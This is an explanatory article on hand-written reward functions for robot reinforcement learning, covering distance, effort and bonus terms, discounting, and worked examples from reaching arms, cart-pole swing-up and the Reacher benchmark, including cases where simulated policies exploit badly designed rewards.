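# Hand-engineered reward functions in robotics from the 1990s to the early 2020s

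## Reward functions and the standard recipe

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula called the reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score. Between the early 1990s and the early 2020s, people who trained robots this way mostly wrote the reward function by hand, using a few measurable quantities such as the distance between a gripper and its target.

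Reward functions are attractive because they save the designer work. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013) describe a designer who gives feedback on each step instead of spelling out the movement, and they think this feedback is often far simpler to specify than the behaviour. They also list "goal specification" as one of the field's curses, along with the cost of trials on real hardware.

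### One arm, one target

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm, to bring its gripper to a point in space. The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the situation at one instant. Here it has nine numbers, three each for the gripper's position, the gripper's velocity and the goal's position. The *action* is what the robot does next, here three numbers between −1 and 1 that the simulator scales into a step of at most 5 cm. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, here a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt, and Hao's episodes ended when the gripper came within 3 cm of the goal, or after 100 steps if it never did.

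After each step the reward function produces a number, r. Training tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of these numbers over the episode with later ones marked down:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, is as much a part of the design as the reward formula. Hao used 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. At 0.9 it would keep less than 0.01%, and training would effectively ignore it. Kober and colleagues warn that a low discount factor makes policies greedy and can make even the mathematically optimal controller unstable.

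### Dense and sparse rewards

A *sparse* reward is given only on success or failure, while a *dense* reward changes at almost every step. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) defines both for the same task, in which a seven-jointed arm reaches for a 5 cm block. The sparse reward is 1 when the gripper touches the block or comes within 3 cm of its centre, and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is also 1 within 3 cm, but beyond that it is 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres and tanh is a curve that flattens out towards 1. This reward is 0.005 at 30 cm and 0.24 at 10 cm, so the arm is rewarded for getting closer well before it reaches the block.

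A sparse reward describes the task more faithfully than a dense one, but it can be impractical to learn from. A learning algorithm compares attempts to improve a policy, so it has nothing to learn from if every attempt scores zero. Kober and colleagues point out that a real robot may wear out before it first succeeds. Random motion can be enough for plain reaching. A spherical target with a 3 cm radius fills about one part in 240 of a cube 30 cm on a side, so a gripper moving at random will reach it now and then. It is unlikely to succeed by chance if it must also grasp the block, lift it and hold it level. A dense reward gets around this, but the engineer has to guess in advance what progress looks like.

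### The reward and the task metric

Engineers judge a finished robot by a *task metric*, most often the success rate, rather than by its reward. The learning algorithm normally has no access to this metric.

A policy can receive a high reward while failing the task completely. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) describes a simulated two-segment arm that received a reward of e^(−d) at each step, where d was the gripper's distance from the target. The gripper learned to circle the target without ever reaching it. Circling at a distance of 0.1 gave a reward of 0.90 per step, or about 900 over a full 1,000-step episode. The fix was to multiply the reward by how much closer the gripper had moved to the target in that step, so that circling at a constant distance gave no reward.

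Engineers can also pick a bad metric. Hao's arm had to get past two pillars, but the simulated pillars had no solid body, so the gripper could pass through one and still reach the goal. The plain success rate stayed near 100% even for policies that hit a pillar in 80% of episodes. Hao therefore counted only the episodes that reached the goal without a collision. By that measure, the success rate of policies trained without a clearance term in the reward fell from 92.5% to 9.5% as the pillars' radius grew from 3 cm to 5.5 cm.

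### The three-term formula

Hand-written rewards for reaching, and a good many for harder tasks, are mostly variations on this:

r = −w_d·d − w_a·‖a‖² + b·[1 if d is below ε]

Here d is the distance from the gripper to the goal, a is the action, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its components. The gripper counts as having arrived when it is within the tolerance ε of the goal, and the bracket equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The engineer picks the weights w_d, w_a and b.

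Set w_d = 1, w_a = 0.01, b = 1 and ε = 0.02 m. With the gripper 30 cm away and moving, at ‖a‖² = 0.5, the reward is

r = −0.30 − 0.01 × 0.5 + 0 = −0.305

With the gripper 1 cm away and no action, it is

r = −0.01 − 0 + 1 = 0.99

Most of the gap between these two numbers comes from the bonus. The action penalty is only 0.005, the same as half a centimetre of distance.

The clearest evidence on what each term does comes from *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), which trained more than 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. It used rewards built from the same three terms: distance, effort and bonus. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display.

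The distance term guides the search. With the bonus alone, the arm mostly learned to press the green button and moved erratically for the other three. A larger bonus did not help.

The bonus b makes finishing the task worthwhile. With the distance term alone, the arm touched the correct button from the side without pressing it. In a pointing task, where the fingertip had to stay inside a sphere for half a second, it hovered near the boundary. The distance term is weak at close range. In the worked example without b, being 1 cm from the target instead of 3 cm adds only 0.02 to the reward per step, which an action with ‖a‖² = 2 would cancel. With b, it adds 1.02. In both tasks, policies that lacked either term succeeded less than 25% of the time, and most policies that had both came close to 100%.

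The action penalty discourages violent or jerky motion. Kober and colleagues note that a table tennis robot that hits very hard may score well but wear itself out or break, and that simple models of a robot capture rapid back-and-forth commands badly. The penalty matters less in simulation. Selder and colleagues trained successful arms without an effort term, and they advise leaving it out unless the movement trembles. It can also do harm. When they combined an effort term with the bonus and dropped the distance term, the arm did not move in either the button or the pointing task. Staying still there is a *local optimum*, a behaviour that every small change makes worse although a quite different behaviour would be better. Any movement is penalised, and the arm receives no bonus until the finger happens to land on the target.

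In the same experiments, an arm that had to follow a moving sphere learned to track it accurately from the bonus alone, contrary to the recipe. Perhaps the sphere's movement, combined with a bonus for every step inside it, gave the untrained arm many chances to get reward by accident.

The minus sign in front of the distance also matters. Under e^(−d), an arm could keep collecting reward without reaching the goal. Under −d, it is penalized for every step it spends away from the goal, so a slow arm scores lower if the episode ends on arrival. But anything else that ends the episode also stops the penalties. In preliminary runs, Hao ended episodes at the first collision, and the policy without a clearance term collapsed to hitting a pillar every time. Hao treated this as a failure to learn, but the policy may have hit the pillar because crashing ended the penalties.

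Published versions differ in the details. The position reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Stage Incentive Mechanism of Dense Reward* (2020) is −d, where d is the distance to the target, plus 1 inside a tolerance of 0.01, with no action penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks in the Neurorobotics Platform* (2022), the reward is −d outside the tolerance and a flat 1 inside it. The reaching reward in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023) has a distance term, a bonus inside the tolerance that grows as the joints slow down, and penalties for speed, jerky actions, straying from a default pose and nearing the joint limits.

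### Where the distance and effort terms come from

Control engineers had written costs of this shape long before anyone trained an arm by trial and error. The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of optimal control, applies to systems whose state changes linearly. It minimises a running cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where x is the deviation from the target, u is the control signal, and Q and R are weights. Reversing the sign turns the cost into a reward, and if R is w_a times the identity matrix, the control term is exactly w_a‖a‖². The regulator squares the deviation, while the recipe usually takes the plain distance, which keeps the reward for each centimetre of progress constant near the goal. Going from 2 cm to 1 cm gains 0.01 under the plain distance and 0.0003 under the squared one. The arms that Selder and colleagues trained on squared distance pressed their buttons considerably more slowly.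 The recipe's bonus has no counterpart in the regulator, because a sudden jump is not quadratic. The regulator also needs an exact model and solves an equation for the best controller, whereas reinforcement learning, as Kober and colleagues put it, works on measured data and rewards. Engineers already chose Q and R by simulating, looking at the result and adjusting.

### Write, train, watch, change

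Later work kept this loop, in which the engineer writes a reward formula, trains a policy, watches the robot, changes the weights and trains again. Watching is necessary because a policy can earn a high return while failing at the task, as when an arm circles its target instead of reaching it. Changing the weights also changes the scale of the return, so only the task metric can be compared before and after a change.

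Each iteration of the loop can be slow. Selder and colleagues needed 12 to 72 hours for a single training run, so testing five settings with three runs each would take 180 to 1,080 hours of computing. Success rates can also change abruptly with a weight. In the button task, they were low with a bonus of 0.25 but reached 100% with a bonus of 0.5 for all but one of the effort models.

Sometimes reweighting the existing terms is not enough. Hao's policies cleared the pillars by only 9.6 mm. Raising the collision penalty 25-fold increased the clearance to 9.9 mm, and raising it 50-fold increased it to 17.3 mm, though the latter result varied between runs. Adding a penalty for being within 8 cm of a pillar increased the clearance to 47.9 mm. The collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, so a larger one still doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wide berth. However, Selder and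 colleagues warn that adding a penalty for each unwanted behaviour tends to produce complicated, overfitted formulas.

Many researchers never go through this trial and error. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most work reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made rewards, and that reward design becomes a serious problem again once someone builds a real application. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, call repeated testing essential because of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Surveys of practitioners, discussed later, measure how common trial and error is.

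### What the recipe takes for granted

A reward is in *closed form* if it is an explicit formula that a program can compute from quantities it can measure. Distance qualifies because it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two positions' coordinates. "The table looks tidy" does not qualify unless someone defines tidiness in terms of measurements. The standard recipe is in closed form, and it assumes that the program can measure the relevant quantities, that the distance shrinks along the way to success, and that the engineer can trade the terms off against each other using fixed weights.

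Measurement is easy in a simulator, which stores every coordinate. On a real robot it is harder, and Kober and colleagues write that it is often unrealistic to assume that the robot's true state is fully observable and free of noise. However, the reward function needs its measurements only during training. Hao's reward function used the position and size of the pillars, and the policy learned to avoid them without receiving either measurement.

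Shrinking distance is an assumption about the search. Hao placed the pillars so that the straight line from the start to every goal crossed at least one of them, which forced the arm to swing out. The recipe copes with a mild detour like this, since the return adds up the whole episode and a few steps at a slightly larger d cost little. Hao even included a term that paid for progress and never charged for retreat, and dropping it hardly changed the results. The trouble starts when success lies beyond a long stretch of growing distance, because a policy that changes in small steps would have to get worse before it got better. A shorter distance can also be beside the point. Kober and colleagues give the example of a robot that bounces a ball on a racket. If the reward includes the distance between the ball and the desired top of its flight, the racket can simply lift the ball up there and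 hold it. (Potential-based shaping, the subject of a later section, pays for progress in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged.)

Fixed weights apply the same trade-off in every situation. At w_a = 0.01, an action with ‖a‖² = 0.5 is penalized as much as 5 mm of distance, whether the gripper is crossing empty space or about to touch a wine glass. Hao's default penalty of 0.2 for a step inside a pillar equals the penalty for one step spent 20 cm further from the goal, which is small enough that cutting through can compete with going round. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the alternative, a vector of rewards that keeps the aims separate, but concede that somebody still has to balance them. Weights also don't carry over from one formula to the next. In the pointing task of Selder and colleagues, arms trained with an effort penalty and the plain distance succeeded, but with the same kind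 of penalty and an exponential version of the distance, some stayed outstretched and couldn't reach into the sphere.

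## Cart-pole: a point for every step the pole stays up

Cart-pole is a balancing task whose usual reward is one point for every step the pole stays up, with no distance term, action penalty or goal bonus. A cart rolls along a straight track with a pole hinged to its top, and no motor drives the hinge. The controller can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. When the pole tips to the right, the controller has to push the cart to the right to move the base back under the top.

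### Two versions of the reward

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, trained a small learning system to balance a simulated pole. Anderson's follow-up, *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (1987), gives the exact signal, a reward of −1 when the pole leans more than 12° from vertical or the cart goes more than 2.4 m from the middle of the track, and 0 at every other step. The learner gets no other information about the goal, and a failure ends the episode.

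BOXES, an earlier program by Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers, sorted states into boxes and learned a push for each. It also learned only from failures. Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal thought this wasted information. They added positive reinforcement whenever the system returned to a state that had not led to a fall, and both BOXES and the 1983 learner improved faster.

In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a free library of test tasks, and its CartPole task reversed the sign of the reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the manual page for the library's successor, Gymnasium, the reward is +1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls. The limits are still 12° for the pole and 2.4 m for the cart. The four numbers that describe the state start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, and the episode stops after 500 steps, or 200 in the older version. Gymnasium also has an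 option to use the 1983 reward.

The two rewards are closer than they look. With discount factor γ, a fall at step n gives a return of 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) under the +1 reward, and −γⁿ⁻¹ under the failure signal. At γ = 0.99, for any episode that ends in a fall,

return under +1 per step = 100 + 99 × (return under −1 at failure)

With discounting, the two versions therefore rank policies in the same order, apart from a small effect of the 500-step cut-off. Without discounting, the failure signal adds up to −1 whether the pole falls at step 12 or step 400, whereas the +1 rewards still add up to the number of steps.

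### Why so plain a reward is enough

A program can detect failure by comparing measurements of the cart's position and the pole's angle with a limit for each, so nobody has to define good balancing.

The pole also starts upright, so the learner begins in the position it has to maintain. Anderson found that a controller pushing at random lasted about 12 steps on average. Some attempts last longer than others, so the learner can compare them from the start, unlike an arm learning to grasp and lift from a sparse reward.

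The controller can be very simple as well. Within 12° of vertical, a weighted sum is enough: push right if

w₁·(cart position) + w₂·(cart velocity) + w₃·(pole angle) + w₄·(pole angular velocity) > 0

and push left otherwise. Training only has to find four weights, and luck will often do. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, drew 10,000 controllers of this kind at random and ran each for 20 episodes of the 200-step version, with no learning at all. (Their networks had eight weights, four for each direction, but only the difference between the two sets affects the choice.) More than 3% averaged above 195 steps, the usual standard for solving the task. At 3%, a person guessing weights would need about 33 tries on average, and would have a 95% chance of success within 100.

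When Oller and colleagues sorted the cart-pole controllers by average score, the scores rose smoothly, so a learner can improve through small changes with little risk of getting stuck in a local optimum. They found the opposite in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock itself out of a valley. Most random controllers there got the minimum score, so a learner usually can't tell which changes help. They called cart-pole trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms. Success on it is also weak evidence that simple rewards work in general. Researchers still use cart-pole. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) asks Claude, a language model, to write a CartPole policy's weights by reasoning alone, with no training or test runs.

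An adequate reward doesn't guarantee learning. Anderson's system had one network to choose the push and another to predict failure, and he compared one-layer and two-layer versions under the same −1 signal. After 500,000 steps, the one-layer system lasted about 16 steps per attempt, barely better than random, while the two-layer system averaged 120,000. An engineer who saw only the one-layer result might well have blamed the reward. A one-layer network can represent a good policy, but its weighted sum cannot represent the danger of falling, which is high when the pole is falling to either side and low in between. Anderson had also made the task harder by deliberately shifting the inputs away from zero.

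### What the reward leaves unsaid

Neither version of the reward includes a term for keeping the cart near the middle. The controller learns to do this because the track ends. Anderson's trained controller held the pole slightly to the left of vertical when the cart was near the right end, which led to more pushes to the left and brought the cart back. In the mailing-list thread *Cart pole regulator with neural network apporimation*, Anderson (2016) wrote that people often use cart-pole to show how rewarding one variable, such as the pole's angle, can bring the others under control too. He advised watching the trained controller from many different starting states, since a single start can hide poor behaviour.

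The step limit can also hide drift. A step lasts 0.02 seconds in the 1980s simulation, according to the program Colorado State University hosts, and in Gym, so 500 steps last 10 seconds. A cart that drifts steadily at 0.2 m/s travels 2 m in that time and gets the full 500 points, but it would run off the track two seconds later. *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning* (2020) raised the target to 100,000 steps, about 33 minutes, to make the problem harder. A controller that drifts at that speed would fail this test early.

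The failure signal also worked on hardware. In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) ran the 1983 controller on a real pendulum and reported that it improved as it learned. They believed they were the first to do this in real time.

### The sign of the reward and the end of the episode

If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes nothing about which policy is best. In cart-pole the policy decides how long the episode lasts, so the constant matters a great deal. These are the returns at a discount factor of 0.99:

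| Reward | Fall at step 10 | Fall at step 20 | Still up at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per step | 9.6 | 18.2 | 99.3 |
| −1 at failure, otherwise 0 | −0.91 | −0.83 | 0 |
| −1 per step | −9.6 | −18.2 | −99.3 |

The bottom row shows an easy mistake to make. A penalty of 1 per step is a sensible reward for reaching a target, because it encourages the robot to finish quickly. In cart-pole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so the same penalty makes dropping the pole as fast as possible the best policy. A learning algorithm that finds this policy is working correctly.

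An engineer could keep the −1 per step and add a penalty P for falling, but P has to be large. A fall at step n then gives a return of

−100 + γⁿ⁻¹ × (99 − P)

Staying up longer is better than falling sooner only if the penalty for falling, P, is above 99. A penalty of 10 is ten times the size of the −1 reward, but the best policy would still be to fall as soon as possible.

The same arithmetic can go wrong in the other direction when the episode ends in success. Suppose a gripper gets up to 1 per step for being close to its goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode with a bonus of 10. A gripper that hovers beside the goal at 0.9 per step for 100 steps gets

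0.9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 57

It would be giving up 57 to collect 10, so the best policy is to stay close without arriving.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat derive the general condition in *Reward function and initial values*. If every ordinary step gives a reward of r and reaching the goal gives a one-time bonus, the bonus has to exceed r/(1 − γ), the value of collecting r forever. For 0.9 per step at a discount factor of 0.99, that is 90. When the bonus is smaller, the best policy avoids the goal. At a discount factor of 0.9 the threshold falls to 9, and the bonus of 10 is enough.

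The engineer can fix this by raising the bonus above 90, or by making the reward for ordinary steps zero or negative, so that any positive bonus makes arriving worthwhile. The engineer can also let the episode continue after arrival and keep rewarding the gripper for staying at the goal.

### When the pole starts at the bottom

The +1 reward stops working if the pole starts hanging down. The 12° limit would end the episode immediately. Without the limit, every step would give +1 whatever the cart did, so all policies would score the same. This version of the task, called swing-up, is also harder to control. The cart has to move back and forth until the pole has enough momentum to reach the top, then slow the pole down and balance it.

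When a reward is given only for success, few learners will find it. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) set up a swing-up task in DeepMind's Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems, with a reward of +1 only when the pole was within about 18° of vertical, the cart was within 0.1 of the centre and both were moving slowly. Moving the cart incurred a penalty of 0.1. Only one of the methods compared, which was designed for exploration, ever got a positive reward. The penalty makes the search harder because standing still becomes a local optimum, as it did for the simulated arm trained with an effort penalty and no distance term.

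The Control Suite's ordinary swing-up task pays for height instead. Its reward is a product of four factors:

r = (1 + cos θ)/2 × C × V × F

Here θ is the pole's angle from vertical, so the height factor is 0 when the pole hangs down, 0.5 when it is level and 1 when it is upright. C is 1 when the cart is at the centre and 0.55 when it is 2 m away. V is 1 when the pole is still and 0.55 when it turns at 5 radians per second. F is 1 with no force and 0.8 with full force. If the pole is level and turning at 5 radians per second, and the cart is at the centre under full force, the reward is 0.5 × 1 × 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.22. If the pole is upright and still, and the cart is at the centre with no force, the reward is 1.

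Multiplying the factors removes the incentive to avoid penalties by standing still. With the pole at the bottom, the reward is 0 however hard the cart pushes, so the penalties don't discourage the first swings. They lower the reward only once the pole has risen. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the agent has no reason to end it early or prolong it.

Rewarding height is still imperfect, because the pole has to come down between swings and the reward falls each time it does. Matignon and colleagues tested several rewards on a similar problem, a motor-driven pendulum too weak to lift itself in one go. Their algorithm starts with a guess about the value of each action and corrects it with experience. Rewarding height, with cos θ as the reward and starting guesses of 0, gave results they called disappointing. The reward was positive above horizontal, so states the pendulum had already visited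 there looked better than unvisited ones, and it kept going back to them. A reward of 1 within 45° of vertical and 0 elsewhere was also very hard to learn from with starting guesses of 0. It worked better with guesses of 0.1, because each visit to a state with no reward lowered that state's value and sent the pendulum somewhere new. The pendulum learned fastest with a reward that rose smoothly to a peak at the top, combined with starting guesses that were higher near the top.

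After 10,000 attempts, though, every combination kept the pendulum up for about 14 of the 20 seconds. In this task, the choice of reward changed how long learning took but made little difference to the final result.

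## Reacher: an arm paid for closeness to a target

Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm that moves in a plane and must bring its fingertip to a target. Its reward is the negative distance between fingertip and target, minus a penalty for effort. Unlike cart-pole, which needs no distance term, Reacher relies almost entirely on one. OpenAI added the arm to Gym in 2016, and Gymnasium still includes it. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, hundreds if not thousands of papers have used this family of simulated robots, although the models date from around 2012 and are not realistic.

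### The task and its formula

Each episode starts with the arm nearly straight and nearly still, and a target at a random point in a disc of radius 0.2 m around the base. The action is two numbers between −1 and 1, the torques in newton metres at the two joints. The policy receives ten numbers: the sine and cosine of each joint angle, the target's two coordinates, the two joint speeds, and the horizontal and vertical gap between fingertip and target. An episode lasts 50 steps of 0.02 seconds, so the arm has one second to reach the target. No action ends the episode early, so the arm can't gain reward that way, as a cart-pole with a badly designed reward can.

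If e is the vector from the fingertip to the target and ‖e‖ is its length, the reward is

r = −w_d·‖e‖ − w_a·‖a‖²

This is the standard recipe without the goal bonus. In version 4 of the task, documented in an older edition of the Farama Foundation's *Reacher*, both weights were 1 and users could change them only by writing extra code. Version 5 made them adjustable. The current edition lists the default w_a as 0.1, but according to its version history the defaults are effectively the same as in version 4, which would make w_a 1. The 0.1 may have been copied by mistake from the page for Pusher, a related task with that weight. Anyone comparing results should set the weight explicitly.

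Version 5 also corrected the distance term. Earlier code measured the distance before the simulator applied the action, so each reward used the fingertip's position from one step earlier. Over an episode, the old formula adds up the distances at steps 0 to 49 and the new one those at steps 1 to 50. The old total therefore includes the starting distance, which the arm cannot influence, instead of the final one. This hardly changed which behaviour was best, except that the final action could incur the effort penalty but could not improve the distance reward.

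### Why following the distance works

Suppose both links are 0.1 m long, so that the arm just reaches the edge of the disc. The *Jacobian*, J, is a table of how far the fingertip moves in each direction per radian of turn at each joint. When the joints turn, the distance part of the reward changes at the rate

Jᵀe/‖e‖

which is a list of two numbers, one per joint. Put the base at the origin with the first link pointing right and the elbow bent at a right angle, so that the fingertip is at (0.1, 0.1). The target is at (−0.05, 0.1), 15 cm to the left. Turning the shoulder anticlockwise moves the fingertip at a rate of (−0.1, 0.1) metres per radian, and turning the elbow moves it at (−0.1, 0). The formula gives 0.1 for each joint. If either joint turns by 0.1 radian, about 6°, the fingertip gets about 1 cm closer.

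Away from the target, this gradient is zero only if Jᵀe is zero. The determinant of J is 0.1 × 0.1 × the sine of the elbow angle, so J is invertible unless the elbow is fully straight or fully folded, and Jᵀe can be zero only in those poses. There, the joints can move the fingertip only at right angles to the arm, so the gradient is zero when the target also lies on the line of the arm.

Even then the arm isn't trapped, because none of these poses is a local optimum for a target within reach. If the arm is straight and points through a target 10 cm from the base, with the fingertip 10 cm too far out, bending the elbow slightly while turning the shoulder half as far the other way pulls the fingertip in. These poses do slow progress, though, and the arm starts near one. With the elbow bent by 0.1 radian and the target straight back along the arm, the reward improves by only 0.005 per radian,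 a twentieth of the rate in the example above.

The reward has a gradient at nearly any pose, so about half of all small joint movements bring the fingertip closer to the target. This makes many of the learning algorithm's trials informative, even though the algorithm isn't given the Jacobian.

Jᵀe/‖e‖ is also the pair of torques that a one-newton pull on the fingertip towards the target would produce. Since the arm's actions are torques, a good policy can be close to a formula that pulls the fingertip towards the target and brakes in proportion to speed.

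Several features of the task make this possible. The fingertip is fixed to the second link, so the motors move it directly and its distance to the target changes within a few steps. The arm never touches anything, so small changes in torque produce small changes in its path, without the jumps that contact causes. Each episode also lasts only 50 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the last reward keeps 61% of its weight, so even a learner that discounts future rewards fairly heavily has an incentive to reach the target.

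### When effort costs too much

An arm that stays 0.2 m from its target for all 50 steps of an episode loses 50 × 0.2 = 10 in reward. Suppose it instead moves to the target in 10 steps at a steady speed, with a torque of 0.1 at each of its two joints. Its distance averages about 0.1 m on the way, so it loses about 10 × 0.1 = 1 for distance and 10 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.2 for effort. It loses nothing in the remaining 40 steps, so the total is about 1.2.

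Multiplying the action penalty by 100 raises the total penalty for the same movement to 21, with 1 for distance and 20 for effort, so standing still is better. The two options are equal when the action penalty is 45 times its original size. If the default weight is really 0.1, the hundredfold increase brings the effort penalty to only 2 and the total to 3, so the arm should still move.

Standing still scores better than that movement, but some slower movements score better than standing still. If speed is proportional to torque, as it roughly is in a joint with strong friction, a torque of 0.02 takes all 50 steps to bring the fingertip to the target. The distance penalty is 5 and the effort penalty, with its hundredfold weight, is 100 × 50 × 0.0008 = 4, for a total of 9, compared with 10 for standing still. A torque of 0.0125 moves the fingertip only 12.5 cm of the way but lowers the total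 to about 8.4. The best policy under this reward is a slow drift that never reaches the target, and its learning curve would be hard to distinguish from that of an arm that had learned nothing.

The slow drift is worthwhile because the torque penalty is squared. Halving the torque halves the speed and doubles the number of steps, but it quarters the penalty per step, so the total torque penalty halves. If the penalty were instead on the size of the torque, |a|, halving the torque would only halve the penalty per step, and the total would be the same at any speed. If the weight were then so high that a fast trip was not worthwhile, a slow one would be worse, because the arm would spend longer away from the target.

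### The shape of the distance term

The table compares a reward of minus the distance to the target with three alternatives. The middle columns give the extra reward per step for being 1 mm closer, and the last column gives the reward lost per step by stopping 1 cm short of the target.

| Distance term | 1 mm closer, at 0.1 m | 1 mm closer, at 0.01 m | Stopping 1 cm short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, −d | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
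| Squared, −d² | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Exponential, e^(−10d) | 0.0037 | 0.0090 | 0.095 |
| Logarithmic, −log(d² + 0.00001) | 0.020 | 0.18 | 2.4 |

The logarithmic term comes from *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, in which Levine, Finn and colleagues (2016) trained a real robot on tasks such as screwing on a bottle cap. They combined it with a squared term, which gives the strongest incentive to move closer when the hand is far from the target. Near the target, where the squared term has little effect, the logarithm provides most of the incentive.

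How close each reward term brings the arm to the target depends on the effort penalty for each millimetre. Suppose the arm has to hold itself against a spring, so that every millimetre closer adds 0.00005 per step to the penalty. With the squared term, the arm stops 2.5 cm short, because beyond that point the added penalty exceeds the gain from being closer. With the linear term, it goes all the way. If each millimetre adds 0.002 instead, an arm with the linear term stays where it is. The exponential term still makes moving closer worthwhile from within 16 cm, and the logarithmic term does so from anywhere in the arm's reach, down to a fraction of a millimetre from the target. In Reacher, nothing pushes the fingertip back, so the arm needs effort only to reach the target, not to stay there, and even the squared term has its best value exactly on the target. Noise is more likely to limit precision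 there, because a gain of 0.0001 per step is easy to lose among the differences between random targets.

Steeper terms have drawbacks too. The exponential is nearly flat far from the target. At 0.4 m, the greatest separation possible in Reacher, moving a millimetre closer raises the reward by less than a fifth as much as it does under the linear term, which may be why some of the arms that Selder and colleagues trained on an exponential distance stayed outstretched. The logarithm changes so fast near the target that a small wobble moves the reward more than a whole approach does under the linear term. It also swamps an action penalty whose weight the engineer tuned for −d. The constant inside the logarithm limits its slope. With a constant of 0.00001, the slope peaks about 3 mm from the target and decreases closer in.

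Variants of Reacher use several of these shapes. The Farama Foundation's *mo reacher* has an arm with four targets and a separate reward of 1 − 4d² for each, where d is the distance in metres. The reward is 0.96 at 10 cm and 0.9996 at 1 cm, so moving those 9 cm closer adds very little. The code of *simple reacher* uses the linear distance and includes commented-out squared and exponential versions, presumably from earlier attempts. It adds the distance term only after a set number of steps. Before then, the reward only penalizes effort, so the arm gains nothing by reaching the target early.

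### The sparse version

The DeepMind Control Suite has its own two-joint reacher, with a reward of 1 for every step the fingertip is inside the target and 0 otherwise. The target is large in the easy task and small in the hard one. There is no action penalty, and the episode runs for 1,000 steps, so a return of 800 means the fingertip spent 800 steps inside the target. The return can therefore be used directly as a task metric, unlike a sum of distances and torques.

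The target's size determines how often the fingertip reaches it by chance. A target 5 cm in radius covers about 6% of a disc with a radius of 20 cm, and one of 1.5 cm covers about 0.6%. The size also determines how precisely the arm learns to reach, because the edge of the target earns the same reward as the centre. The policy gains nothing by moving the fingertip further in, except a lower risk of slipping out.

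### Adding the effort penalty later

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, added an effort penalty to 15 Control Suite tasks, including reacher and cart-pole. They subtracted the absolute size of the actions, multiplied by a weight of 0.5 or 1, from the original reward, which lies between 0 and 1 per step. One group of policies trained on the full reward throughout. The other followed a *reward curriculum*, training on the original reward alone until the policy had made enough progress, then on the full reward. The program stored both rewards for every step so that the learner could reuse its early experience after the switch.

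They ran this with two standard learning algorithms. SAC gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and TD3 adds random noise to the actions of a policy that would otherwise do the same thing every time. Each setting had four runs of 2 million steps. These are the average scores at a weight of 1:

| Task | SAC | SAC, curriculum | TD3 | TD3, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, large target | 834 | 839 | −264 | 86 |
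| Reacher, small target | 814 | 817 | −845 | −738 |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 911 | 914 | 798 | 847 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | −76 | −79 | 388 | 429 |
| Finger, spinning an object | −118 | 630 | −80 | 561 |

The penalty did no harm to the reacher with SAC, with or without the curriculum. With TD3 the arm mostly failed, because TD3 had trouble with the sparse task itself and not because of the penalty. For a two-motor arm, the score is up to 1 per step for the task minus the average size of the two torques. A score of −845 therefore means that the motors ran at an average of at least 84% of full torque, so the arm was not saving effort by standing still. An earlier version of the paper, by Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), also includes TD3 runs trained without the penalty, which averaged −656 on the small target.

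Those runs also show how noisy the scores are. Without a penalty, the curriculum switches between two identical rewards, so both groups trained on the same reward. Yet they averaged 137 and −91 on the large target. With four runs per setting, a gap of 200 points on this task may be luck.

Cart-pole gave mixed results. Small pushes are the best way to balance a pole, so the penalty doesn't conflict with the task, and Freitag and colleagues found that the curriculum generally made little difference for balancing. Swing-up needs hard pushes. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the curriculum raised SAC's average from 268 to 725 but lowered TD3's from 646 to 209. At a weight of 1, SAC failed with or without the curriculum. Subtracting a separate penalty lowers the reward for the first swings, which the Control Suite's own reward avoids by multiplying its factors.

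The clearest gain was in the finger task, where a two-joint finger has to spin an object on a hinge. TD3 scored −80 at both weights without the curriculum, and 501 and 561 with it. A score of −80 almost certainly means that TD3 had learned to do nothing. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and therefore an average size of 0.08, so a policy that always chose zero torque would lose 80 points over 1,000 steps from the noise alone.

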